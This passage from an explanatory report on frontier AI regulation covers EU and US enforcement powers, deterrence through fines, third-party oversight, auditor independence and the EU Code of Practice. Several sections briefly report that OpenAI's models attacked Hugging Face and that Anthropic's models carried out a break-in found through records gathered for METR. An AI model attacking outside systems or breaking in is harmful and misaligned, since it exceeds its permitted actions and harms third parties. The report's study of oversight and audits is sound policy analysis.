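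The pyramid has weak points higher up. The Commission can ask a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, but this power doesn't extend to Article 55, which contains the safety duties for the most capable models. The Commission can presumably still fine a developer for breaching Article 55, but it can request specific safeguards only after evaluating the model and finding a serious and substantiated concern. The apex is also weaker than the loss of a licence, because the Commission "requests" a withdrawal and the penalty in these articles for ignoring the request is another fine of up to 3%.

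The AI Office has started at the base of the pyramid, with requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and had been very cooperative until then. Developers of models with systemic risk, Mätzler adds, received extra questions about their safety duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, gives the date as 29 August, which may instead be when the responsible commissioner confirmed the requests. It reports more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but the Commission has not published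 the list.

Few people are available to read the answers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that uses the new powers, or roughly one for each recipient. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. To save effort, the Commission has said it will place more trust in developers that sign its code of practice and send more requests to those that don't. This resembles responsive regulation, but tit-for-tat depends on how a company behaves, not on what it has promised by signing.

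### The American pyramid

The three American state laws on frontier AI cover only the lower levels of the enforcement pyramid. At the base, states collect documents and incident reports. One level up, a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, or up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. None of the laws lets officials take a dangerous model off the market.

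Two federal drafts from the autumn of 2026 would add an apex to the pyramid. The first, from Senate negotiators, had no published text when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described it from a Reuters report in September. The draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. The company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

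The second is a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The government would therefore have to go to court under Anthropic's draft, whereas the company would have to under the Senate draft. If the case took two months, the Senate draft would keep the model off the market during that time, while Anthropic's would presumably let it stay on sale unless the court acted sooner. It is also hard to prove that a danger is imminent when officials may understand it poorly until it happens.

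The Senate draft would override state AI laws. Anthropic's draft would override some of them, though the company said it would rewrite that part. If Congress replaced the states' penalties with only a power to block models, federal officials would face the same problem as the television regulator. They could stop a release but would have no proportionate response to a late report or a skipped test.

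### What it takes to deter a large developer

If breaking a rule gains a company *G*, the fine is *F* and the chance of having to pay is *p*, the fine deters a company that thinks only about money when

*pF* > *G*

Suppose a developer has promised to finish safety tests that would delay a release, and the delay would cost it $100 million. A $1 million fine can't deter it from skipping the tests, even if the fine is certain. A court would have to find more than a hundred separate violations before the penalties exceeded the gain.

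Suppose the developer has a turnover of $50 billion and faces the European maximum fine of 3%, or $1.5 billion. The fine deters once the chance of paying it exceeds 100/1,500, or about 7%, which even a small office might achieve.

This result assumes that the Commission imposes the maximum fine, but the Act requires fines to be proportionate. If the developer expected a tenth of the maximum, the chance of being fined would have to exceed 67%. Percentage fines also deter young companies less. For a developer with a turnover of $1 billion, 3% is only $30 million, which is less than the cost of the delay. And if being first to market were worth $2 billion, a fine of $1.5 billion would look worth paying even if it were certain.

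Blocking the model avoids some of these problems. The company loses the revenue it broke the rule to get, so the state doesn't have to estimate how large that revenue would have been.

### Would a government use its apex?

A government may hesitate to withdraw a model that its own hospitals, banks and security services use every day. A developer that knows this has much less reason to fear the sanction at the apex of the pyramid. The EU would also have to act mainly against American companies, which could bring it into conflict with the US government. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that an agency can lose its reputation for strength if it has to back down the first time it tries to use its biggest sanction.

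One reply is to narrow the sanction at the apex. A regulator could block one model and leave the developer's older models running, or switch off a dangerous function for most customers. It could also act before release, when nobody depends on the model yet, which is a good reason to give it power over new models even if it can already recall old ones.

A regulator can also reduce its own enforcement costs by having companies pay for investigations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission persuaded companies such as Gulf Oil to pay for independent lawyers, who then reported publicly on what the companies had done wrong and which managers should be removed. The companies cooperated because refusing would have led to harsher action. An AI regulator could similarly offer a developer the choice between paying for an independent investigation and having its next release blocked.

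These replies work best when customers can switch to another developer. If several companies offer similar models, a government can restrict one without losing the technology. If one company is far ahead, the government will be most reluctant to act against that company, even though its models probably most need watching.

### When the first offence may be the last

Under tit-for-tat, every firm can cheat once before the regulator responds. That is acceptable for sulphur pollution, where the result is 50 extra tons of emissions and the agency can do better the next year, but not when a first offence could help someone start a pandemic. Baldwin and Black make the same point about catastrophic risks in general, arguing that starting at the bottom of the pyramid may be the wrong approach.

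Slow procedure makes the problem worse. Before the Commission can fine a developer, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. That step alone could have taken most of the time between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release. If a developer has published a model's weights, a recall cannot retrieve the copies others have downloaded.

However, a regulator does not have to climb every rung. The theory calls for sanctions that match the seriousness of the offence, so a regulator can start near the top for a very serious one. The EU's procedural rules let the European Commission keep a model off the market in urgent cases before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. The last condition limits this power, because a model may be dangerous even if its developer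 followed the rules.

A regulator can also reserve the lower levels of the pyramid for conduct that comes before any harm. If a developer files a late report, hides a test result or refuses access, the regulator can escalate while the danger is still hypothetical. The two can then play several rounds of the game before a catastrophe becomes possible. This works only if someone notices the early offences. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about the attack from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

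The European pyramid may not cover that kind of attack. 虎嗅网 points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they are put on the market, so it is open to dispute whether the safety duties apply to a model still in testing. The Commission may therefore have no enforcement measures available for those models until the developer decides to put them on the market.

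## Tripartism: giving third parties power in oversight

Tit-for-tat enforcement works best when the same officials deal with the same few firms for years. But over that time, officials may come to see things the firm's way or learn that it will bribe them. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore propose tripartism, which adds a third party, usually a public interest group, with its own powers over both the firm and the regulator.

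### Why cooperation invites capture

The study of 96 Australian regulators also found that those preferring cooperation to prosecution tended to oversee few companies in a single industry, send the same inspectors back to the same firms, and recruit many inspectors from the industry. The findings are consistent with these agencies having learned to work well with firms, but also with firms having captured them.

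The usual protections against capture also damage cooperation. An agency can rotate its inspectors, but an inspector who won't be back next year has little reason to build trust. It can also limit inspectors' discretion, but then they can't accept a better safety measure that the rules don't provide for.

Some sympathy for the firm can be useful, however. Suppose a regulator gives the firm's interests a weight of *α* and the public's a weight of 1 − *α*, with these illustrative payoffs:

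| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Public 3, firm 3 | Public 4, firm 0 |
| Firm evades | Public 0, firm 4 | Public 2, firm 2 |

If the firm complies, flexibility is worth 3 to this regulator and strictness 4(1 − *α*), so the regulator is flexible once *α* exceeds 0.25. If the firm evades, strictness is worth 2 and flexibility 4*α*, so the regulator excuses the evasion once *α* exceeds 0.5. Between those values, the regulator is flexible with firms that comply and strict with firms that evade. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture" and want to keep it while preventing capture that leads the regulator to excuse evasion. With other payoffs, a regulator may start excusing evasion as *α* rises before it becomes flexible with firms that comply.

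### What a third party adds

Tripartism gives the group three powers:

- **Information:** the group and all its members can see everything the regulator can see.
- **A seat:** the group takes part when the firm and the regulator negotiate.
- **Standing:** the group can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

Workplace safety is the simplest example. By the early 1990s, most Australian states had moved towards a system in which elected safety representatives could accompany the government inspector, attend the meeting afterwards, read the report, and take enforcement action themselves if the inspector wrongly failed to. Victoria had 14,000 representatives and only 200 government inspectors.

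Giving third parties standing to sue makes regulatory capture more expensive. Suppose lenient treatment is worth $10 million to a firm and winning over the regulator takes $3 million in lobbying, for a gain of $7 million. If three groups can also take the firm to court, and each costs as much to win over as the regulator, the total rises to $12 million, which is more than the lenient treatment is worth. If even one group can't be won over, it can still sue, and the money spent on the others is wasted.

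Firms can capture public interest groups too, and a guardian appointed to watch each group could itself be captured. Ayres and Braithwaite want other groups to be able to compete for the role. They borrow the idea from economics, where a company with few competitors may still keep its prices down if others could easily enter the market. Similarly, a group that is too lenient with a firm should risk losing its seat to another group, and its leaders should risk losing their posts to other members. All the members therefore need the information. Most will ignore it most of the time, but it is enough if a few read it and report problems.

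Businesses worry more about groups that are too aggressive. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that excluding groups encourages them to be aggressive. A group that can't tell whether a firm is complying does best to demand strictness every time. In the table, strictness gives the public a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the firm complies, and 2 instead of 0 if it evades. A group with good information and a permanent seat can reward firms that cooperate. If it still goes to court without good reason, it has to convince a judge.

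The evidence on how such groups behave is thin. John Scholz's study of 34 American states found that workplace safety enforcement was less effective where workers were more involved. But it measured involvement by complaints to the regulator, which workers may file because enforcement is already failing. Rees found that joint safety committees of workers and managers at American worksites solved most problems quickly by agreement. When the two sides disagreed, managers sometimes announced a decision without giving reasons. The groups' weakness may therefore be a bigger problem than their aggression, and Ayres and Braithwaite accept that groups need public money for lawyers and experts. They describe their case for tripartism as purely theoretical.

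In frontier AI, sharing information with every member would be dangerous. A union can safely circulate a report on faulty scaffolding, but a report on how to get round a model's safeguards against biological weapons would help attackers. The regulator would have to restrict such details to a few vetted people, which makes it harder for other members to notice that their representative has become too lenient. The regulator could still publish what the parties agreed and why.

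### Who has which powers in frontier AI

People often describe very different bodies as independent oversight of AI. The table shows which of the three powers each of them has.

| Third party | Information | Seat | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators, such as METR | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Only by invitation | None |
| Government testing institutes in the US and UK | Mostly what developers volunteer | Only by agreement | None |
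| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Unredacted documents, by law | None | None, but the developer must publish their report with redactions |
| Employees who report wrongdoing | Whatever their jobs let them see | Some influence inside the company | Legal protection from retaliation, but no power to enforce the framework |
| Critics who only publish, such as the Midas Project | Public documents and leaks | None | None |

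No group in the table has all three powers, and none can take a developer to court for breaking its safety framework. Under the laws in California, New York and Illinois, only the state's Attorney General can do that. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, which gives them access by law, but they work for the regulator and can't act if it decides to do nothing. (Civil society groups also took part in drafting the EU's code of practice, but that gave them a say over the rules, not over enforcement.)

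Information can be valuable even without the other two powers. Anthropic found its models' January break-in only because it was gathering records for METR. But access that depends on a developer's consent weakens the protection against capture. Involving several groups makes capture harder only if the firm has to win over each of them separately. If they all need the same developer's permission to see its models, the fear of losing access may make all of them more cautious without any effort by the developer.

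Standing to sue would also achieve less in AI than in workplace safety. Under California's SB 53, a group with standing could sue a developer for skipping a promised test, but not for promising too little, because the law sets no minimum level of safety. Standing would help most where an Attorney General lacked the staff or the will to bring a case.

Ayres and Braithwaite allow the third party to be a business rather than a charity. They suggest that car rental companies might be good watchdogs over the quality of cars, because they buy so many. By the same reasoning, companies whose systems AI models might attack could be good watchdogs over hacking risks. They have the expertise and a strong interest in the result, and they don't all depend on developers for access. They would be less useful for dangers such as biological weapons, where the potential victims are the general public.

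### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how fragile access can be when it depends on a company's consent. OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

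The researchers disagreed. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its models' attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter also warned that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

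OpenAI did not say publicly which information it accused the researchers of mishandling, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company is entitled to protect secrets, and giving an evaluator access doesn't permit every employee to share anything they like. But even if OpenAI was right, the company under investigation decided what its employees could tell the investigators, and it punished those it thought had gone too far. Other employees may now be more careful with METR than the rules require, and METR has no legal power to reassure them.

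Whistleblower laws offer limited help. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious catastrophic danger, or a violation of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to act. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators, and it is unclear whether anything the three researchers shared concerned such a danger. A law could protect disclosures to approved evaluators and specify which secrets employees may share with them. Anthropic's agreement with METR does something similar by contract, letting employees share confidential information.

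The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company. That promise is voluntary, so OpenAI could withdraw it.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Auditors with a legal right to information may still depend for their income on the firm they audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, that tested how much this dependence matters.

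Since 1996, highly polluting factories there had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year to measure their emissions and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, although the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

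The trial covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

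Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution, but 59% did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more honest under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than their character. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which could include cutting off a plant's electricity, for those far above the limit.

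This is much stronger evidence than most of the research on self-regulation, because researchers chose at random which plants got the new system. However, the changes were introduced together, so the trial can't show whether assigning auditors at random would have worked without better pay and repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. For example, a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings.

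Illinois's AI audits share the main weakness of Gujarat's old system, because the developer will choose and pay its auditor. Assigning auditors at random would remove their incentive to become known as lenient. Gujarat's repeat checks would be harder to copy. A second evaluator could rerun a test on the same model, but much of an AI audit involves judging whether safeguards and internal controls are good enough, and AI has no equivalent of a pollution limit to judge them against.

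*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes other protections: public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to the companies being audited, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. It notes that strict rules could exclude much of the available talent, because many experts own shares in AI companies. As a compromise, it would let recent employees do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it. These measures would help, but the developer could still choose its auditor.

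### Licensed private overseers

Several proposals would give government-licensed private bodies a larger role than auditing. They differ in how much they require of developers.

| Design | Who pays the private body | Who licenses it | Who can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets | The regulated company, which must buy its services | The government | Presumably the government, which also audits the private body |
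| Ball's private governance | Presumably the developer, which chooses whether to join | A government commission | The commission can revoke the body's licence, and the body can revoke a developer's legal protection |
| Great American AI Act draft | Presumably the developer, which must retain one | The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Presumably the center |

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules, while industry lacks the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. They propose that the government set the required results, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and that licensed private regulators compete to find the best ways of achieving them, perhaps with AI tools of their own.

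This division of work makes sense where the government can measure the results, but it is much less convincing for catastrophic risks, where a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Developers could still compare private regulators on price and convenience and choose the more lenient one, as factories in Gujarat did.

Ball tries to prevent this with shared punishment. Developers that join would undergo an annual audit and receive protection from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misuse their models. If a private body ignored violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and all of its clients would lose their protection. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a body known for leniency. But with only a dozen or so developers, one body might oversee several of the largest. The commission might then hesitate to revoke its licence, since that would also punish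 companies that had done nothing wrong.

Ball's proposal also takes some power away from third parties. Victims of misuse could no longer sue a certified developer unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball thinks courts are badly placed to set safety standards for AI, and that developers shouldn't have to pay for every misuse of their models, just as a phone company shouldn't have to pay for fraud by telephone. But lawsuits let outsiders challenge the arrangement and can force companies to disclose documents. Ayres and Braithwaite would give outsiders more of that power. One of Ball's variations would limit developers' protection from lawsuits to smaller harms, so victims could still sue over the worst disasters.

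The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would make private audits compulsory. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the federal center would certify "independent verification organizations", and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the audits would take place twice a year. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the auditors would check whether a company followed its own framework and whether its safeguards were adequate.

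The draft would also override some state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from one sponsor's office that says the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and state Attorneys General would keep the power to enforce the new standards. State enforcement would preserve a little of the openness to rivals that Ayres and Braithwaite want, because a state could act even if federal officials had grown too close to developers. The federal standards would also include whistleblower protections, although critics of the draft objected that states could no longer go further.

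The sponsors turned the audit proposal into the FRONTIER Act in July. OpenAI has backed it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. By 17 September, however, none of the AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

None of the three designs requires an outside body to assign the overseer, the change in Gujarat that most directly stopped firms from choosing lenient auditors. It would be easy to have the licensing authority assign auditors to developers and pay the auditors from a levy, much as New York already charges developers for its new AI office. It would be harder to give the authority enough expert staff to repeat some of the auditors' tests.

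## Co-regulation and the EU Code of Practice

Outsiders can also influence developers earlier, while the rules are still being written. The EU tried this with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, campaigners and academics. The Code is a form of co-regulation, in which the law sets duties and industry works with others to draft a detailed code for meeting them.

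### Co-regulation, self-regulation and standards

In a 2003 agreement on law-making, the EU's institutions defined co-regulation as an arrangement in which a law sets objectives and entrusts recognised parties in the field, such as companies or non-governmental organisations, with achieving them. Under self-regulation, these parties agree on common guidelines for themselves. The EU's directive on audiovisual media adds that co-regulation needs at least a legal link to the legislator, and that the state should be able to step in if the scheme fails. Christopher Marsden's *Internet Co-Regulation* (2011) treats state involvement as a scale with about a dozen steps, so many real schemes lie in between.

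Suppose a law requires restaurants to serve safe food, and a trade association writes a hygiene code. This is self-regulation if the code has no role in the law, and co-regulation if the law provides for the association to write the code and inspectors accept following it as a way of meeting the duty.

The EU also delegates technical rules to official standards bodies. The European Commission might ask one for a standard on refrigeration, and the law then presumes that a fridge meeting the standard complies. Anyone who disagrees has to prove that it doesn't. The AI Act uses both methods. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe the Code as a temporary tool until such standards exist.

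### A pledge on disinformation that gained legal weight

The EU's code on disinformation began as self-regulation. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the first version in October 2018. In 2020, the Commission found that companies applied the code unevenly, lacked shared definitions and gave outsiders too little data to judge the results. Companies and other groups wrote a stronger version in 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 measures.

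In February 2025 the Commission endorsed this version as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, with effect from July. The act already required the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, such as threats to elections. Signing remained voluntary, but the code became a benchmark for judging whether platforms meet that duty. Independent auditors must now check whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they have signed.

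Twitter left the code in 2023, and shortly before the code gained more legal force, several large platforms dropped some of their commitments, including ones on fact-checking. A 2025 evaluation by the European Digital Media Observatory found that platforms were still doing much less than they had promised. If companies can leave a code or sign only part of it, giving it more legal force may lead them to promise less.

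### How the AI Code came about

Article 56 of the AI Act required the Commission's AI Office to encourage and facilitate the drafting of codes of practice. The office could invite developers and national authorities to take part, and civil society, academics and others could support the process.

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. Counts of the other participants range from nearly 1,000, in AI Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, to more than 1,400, in Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

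The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and collected comments on each. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained commitments, measures for carrying them out and indicators for judging success. The final safety chapter has no indicators. It has ten commitments, down from sixteen in the third draft, but they are broader, so the count is a poor measure of how much the Code requires.

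The most disputed change concerned discrimination. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to assess, but the third draft made assessing it optional. Civil society groups protested, as did members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. As a compromise, the final text requires developers to consider discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks beyond the four they must always assess.

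Companies pushed for a less demanding text. In February 2025, Meta and Google publicly criticised the drafts as unworkable or as going beyond the Act, and the US government objected in April. Two lobbying watchdogs, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, criticised developers' separate workshops with the experts as privileged access. The drafts don't link each change to the comments behind it, so it is hard to tell whose comments changed the text.

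The Code missed its legal deadline of 2 May 2025. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that it appeared on 10 July, three weeks before the duties took effect.

### The ten safety commitments

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is for developers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments.

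| Commitment | What the Code fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety framework | Required contents; a review at least every 12 months | The processes, and when during development to run lighter tests |
| 2. Identifying risks | Four compulsory risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Which other risks are systemic, and the scenarios for each |
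| 3. Analysing risks | State-of-the-art tests; an estimate of probability and severity; monitoring after release | Which tests to use, and whether the estimate is a number or a word such as "moderate" |
| 4. Accepting risks | Measurable risk tiers, a safety margin, and no going ahead if the risk is unacceptable | Where the tiers lie, how large the margin is and what counts as acceptable |
| 5. Safety measures | They must withstand deliberate attack | Which measures to use |
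| 6. Security | A minimum set of attackers to defend against; a list of controls | Alternatives that achieve the same aims as the listed controls |
| 7. Model report | Required contents; an update at least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions | The argument that the risk is acceptable |
| 8. Responsibilities | Four roles: overseeing, managing, monitoring and giving assurance about risk | Who fills each role |
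| 9. Serious incidents | Reporting deadlines of two to 15 days | How to look for incidents, and what to do about them |
| 10. Documentation | Records to keep for at least ten years | What to leave out of public summaries |

Commitment 4 leaves the most important decision, where to set the risk tiers, to the developer. Suppose a developer measures hacking ability by the share of test attacks that its model completes, and sets tiers at 20%, 50% and 80%. A new model scores 45%. The developer must allow for the possibility that its tests understate the model's ability. If it chooses a margin of ten points, it treats the score as 55% and applies the safeguards for the 50% tier before release. These tiers meet the Code's conditions because they are measurable and the model hasn't reached the highest one. But the tiers would also meet those conditions if the middle one were set at 70%, and the model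 would then need only the weaker safeguards for the 20% tier. The developer has to justify its choice, but the Code doesn't specify what level of catastrophic risk is too high.

The Code's testing rules are stricter. Developers must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. They must also have the model tested by outsiders who don't depend on them financially, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they search properly and find nobody qualified. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. SB 53 has no equivalent rules.

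The security requirements are also fairly prescriptive. Developers must protect their models against insiders and against outside groups with roughly ten experienced hackers, several months and a budget of up to €1 million. The listed controls include encrypting model weights and keeping a register of every device that stores them. These duties end once the developer publishes the weights.

Under Commitment 8, a developer can satisfy the rule on monitoring by giving the job to a senior executive who doesn't also run research or product development. The European Commission has since published guidance on this commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

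The AI Office receives the framework before release but may receive much of the evidence afterwards. A developer must finalise its framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market and send an unredacted copy within five business days, which leaves the office about a week to read it. The report on the model itself is due by release. If the office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a short interim report, including the reasons for going ahead, and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. A developer that changes its framework has five business days to send the office the new version and explain the change. California gives developers 30 days to publish a changed framework.

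The Code's incident rules are much broader than California's. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A serious breach must be reported even if nobody is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models fits the five-day category, although it did not meet California's reporting threshold. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development, but whether the Act itself covers models still in testing is open to dispute. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more information about their incidents, including how many there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

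The public may see less under the Code than under SB 53, because the Code requires developers to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### What signing proves

Signing the Code does not by itself show that a developer obeys the AI Act. Under Articles 53 and 55, developers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a European standard is available. These articles give a presumption of conformity to developers that meet a standard, but not to those that rely on a code.

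Commentators have disagreed about whether following the Code creates a presumption of conformity. The compliance website GPAI Safeguards claims that it does, while *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) states that it doesn't. The second view is right. The Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the European Union's July 2026 law amending the AI Act states that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

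| What the developer does | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| Meets a European standard, once one is available | The law presumes that it complies, as far as the standard covers the duty |
| Follows the Code | It can use this as evidence of compliance; the Commission concentrates on checking whether it keeps to the Code, and may reduce a fine |
| Does neither | It must show that its own measures are adequate, and can expect more requests for information and access |

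The Commission expects developers that haven't signed the Code to explain how their own measures comply with the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. These developers don't have to copy the Code, but they may have to justify each difference, so the Code serves as a benchmark for them too.

Signatories can leave at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, though their duties under the Act remain. Until July 2026 the Commission could have approved the Code through a legal act, giving it "general validity" across the EU, but the amendment removed that power. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Commission can still write common rules itself if a code proves inadequate. The wording leaves it unclear whether this still applies once a code has passed its first assessment, as this one did in August 2025.

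### Who signed and who refused

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Many of the others are smaller, and the safety chapter may not apply to them. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright chapter was an overreach.

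Meta refused to sign at all, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice* reported in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Code does go beyond the Act in its detail. Article 55, for example, requires developers to test their models but doesn't mention outside evaluators or a 20-day testing period. But the Code can't add to Meta's legal duties, because Meta may meet them in another way. Refusing to sign may even increase Meta's uncertainty, since it has to persuade the Commission that its alternatives are good enough.

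### What kind of regulation it is

The Code as a whole is co-regulation because the AI Act sets the duties, people outside the legislature wrote the detail, and the Commission assessed the text and can punish breaches of the Act. It is unusual because independent experts, rather than the industry, drafted it.

The Code's safety framework is an example of meta-regulation, with the AI Office as overseer. The underlying duty to assess and reduce risks is management-based regulation. The reporting deadlines resemble ordinary government rules, except that companies agree to them voluntarily.

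The Code is not enforced self-regulation, because the AI Office can't reject a weak framework before it takes effect. A developer that departs from its framework also doesn't automatically break the law. If a developer skips a promised test, the Commission can fine it only by showing that the developer breached the Act, and the developer could argue that it met its duty in another way. In California, failing to follow the framework is itself a violation.

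The Commission's power to make a developer's own commitments binding comes closer to Braithwaite's model, because the company writes the rule, an official decides whether to accept it, and breaking it can lead to a fine. But the Commission would use this power to address a particular problem, whereas Braithwaite wanted approved rules in place from the start.

### Whether the industry had too much influence

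The companies had privileged access to the drafting process, and the final text leaves them to decide how much risk is acceptable. It also defines "best practice" as what developers of these models accept as the best methods. A new developer could therefore meet that definition by copying its competitors, but many provisions require the "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice.

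The usual defence of the companies' influence on the code is that nobody else knew enough. When drafting began in 2024, developers had written almost all the existing safety frameworks and had the most experience of testing frontier models. Independent scientists understood the research but had little access to unreleased models. If the experts drafting the code had ignored the companies, they might have required tests that didn't work or security controls that nobody could install. Meta's refusal to sign the code also shows that the companies didn't get everything they wanted.

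This is a good argument for consulting developers about tests and security, but a poor one for letting them set the acceptable level of risk. As Hadfield and Clark argue, industry lacks the democratic authority for that decision. The EU's 2003 agreement ruled out co-regulation where fundamental rights or important political choices were at stake. Its 2016 replacement has no such rule, but the reason for the rule still applies. In fairness, the Act gave the thirteen experts no level of acceptable risk to work from, and because they were unelected, they had no better claim to choose one than the companies did.

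The argument from knowledge should also weaken as officials learn more. Model reports must include at least five random samples from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for many more. In November 2026, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties still relied on what developers said about themselves. Uuk reports that they asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, including their test results.

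The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. It could then propose minimum levels for the risk tiers, but they would apply only to companies that signed the new version.

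## Cosmetic compliance and paper safety systems

The EU's AI Office, like the American states, judges developers largely by documents the developers write. But a company can produce impressive documents without becoming any safer.

### Three ways to be safe only on paper

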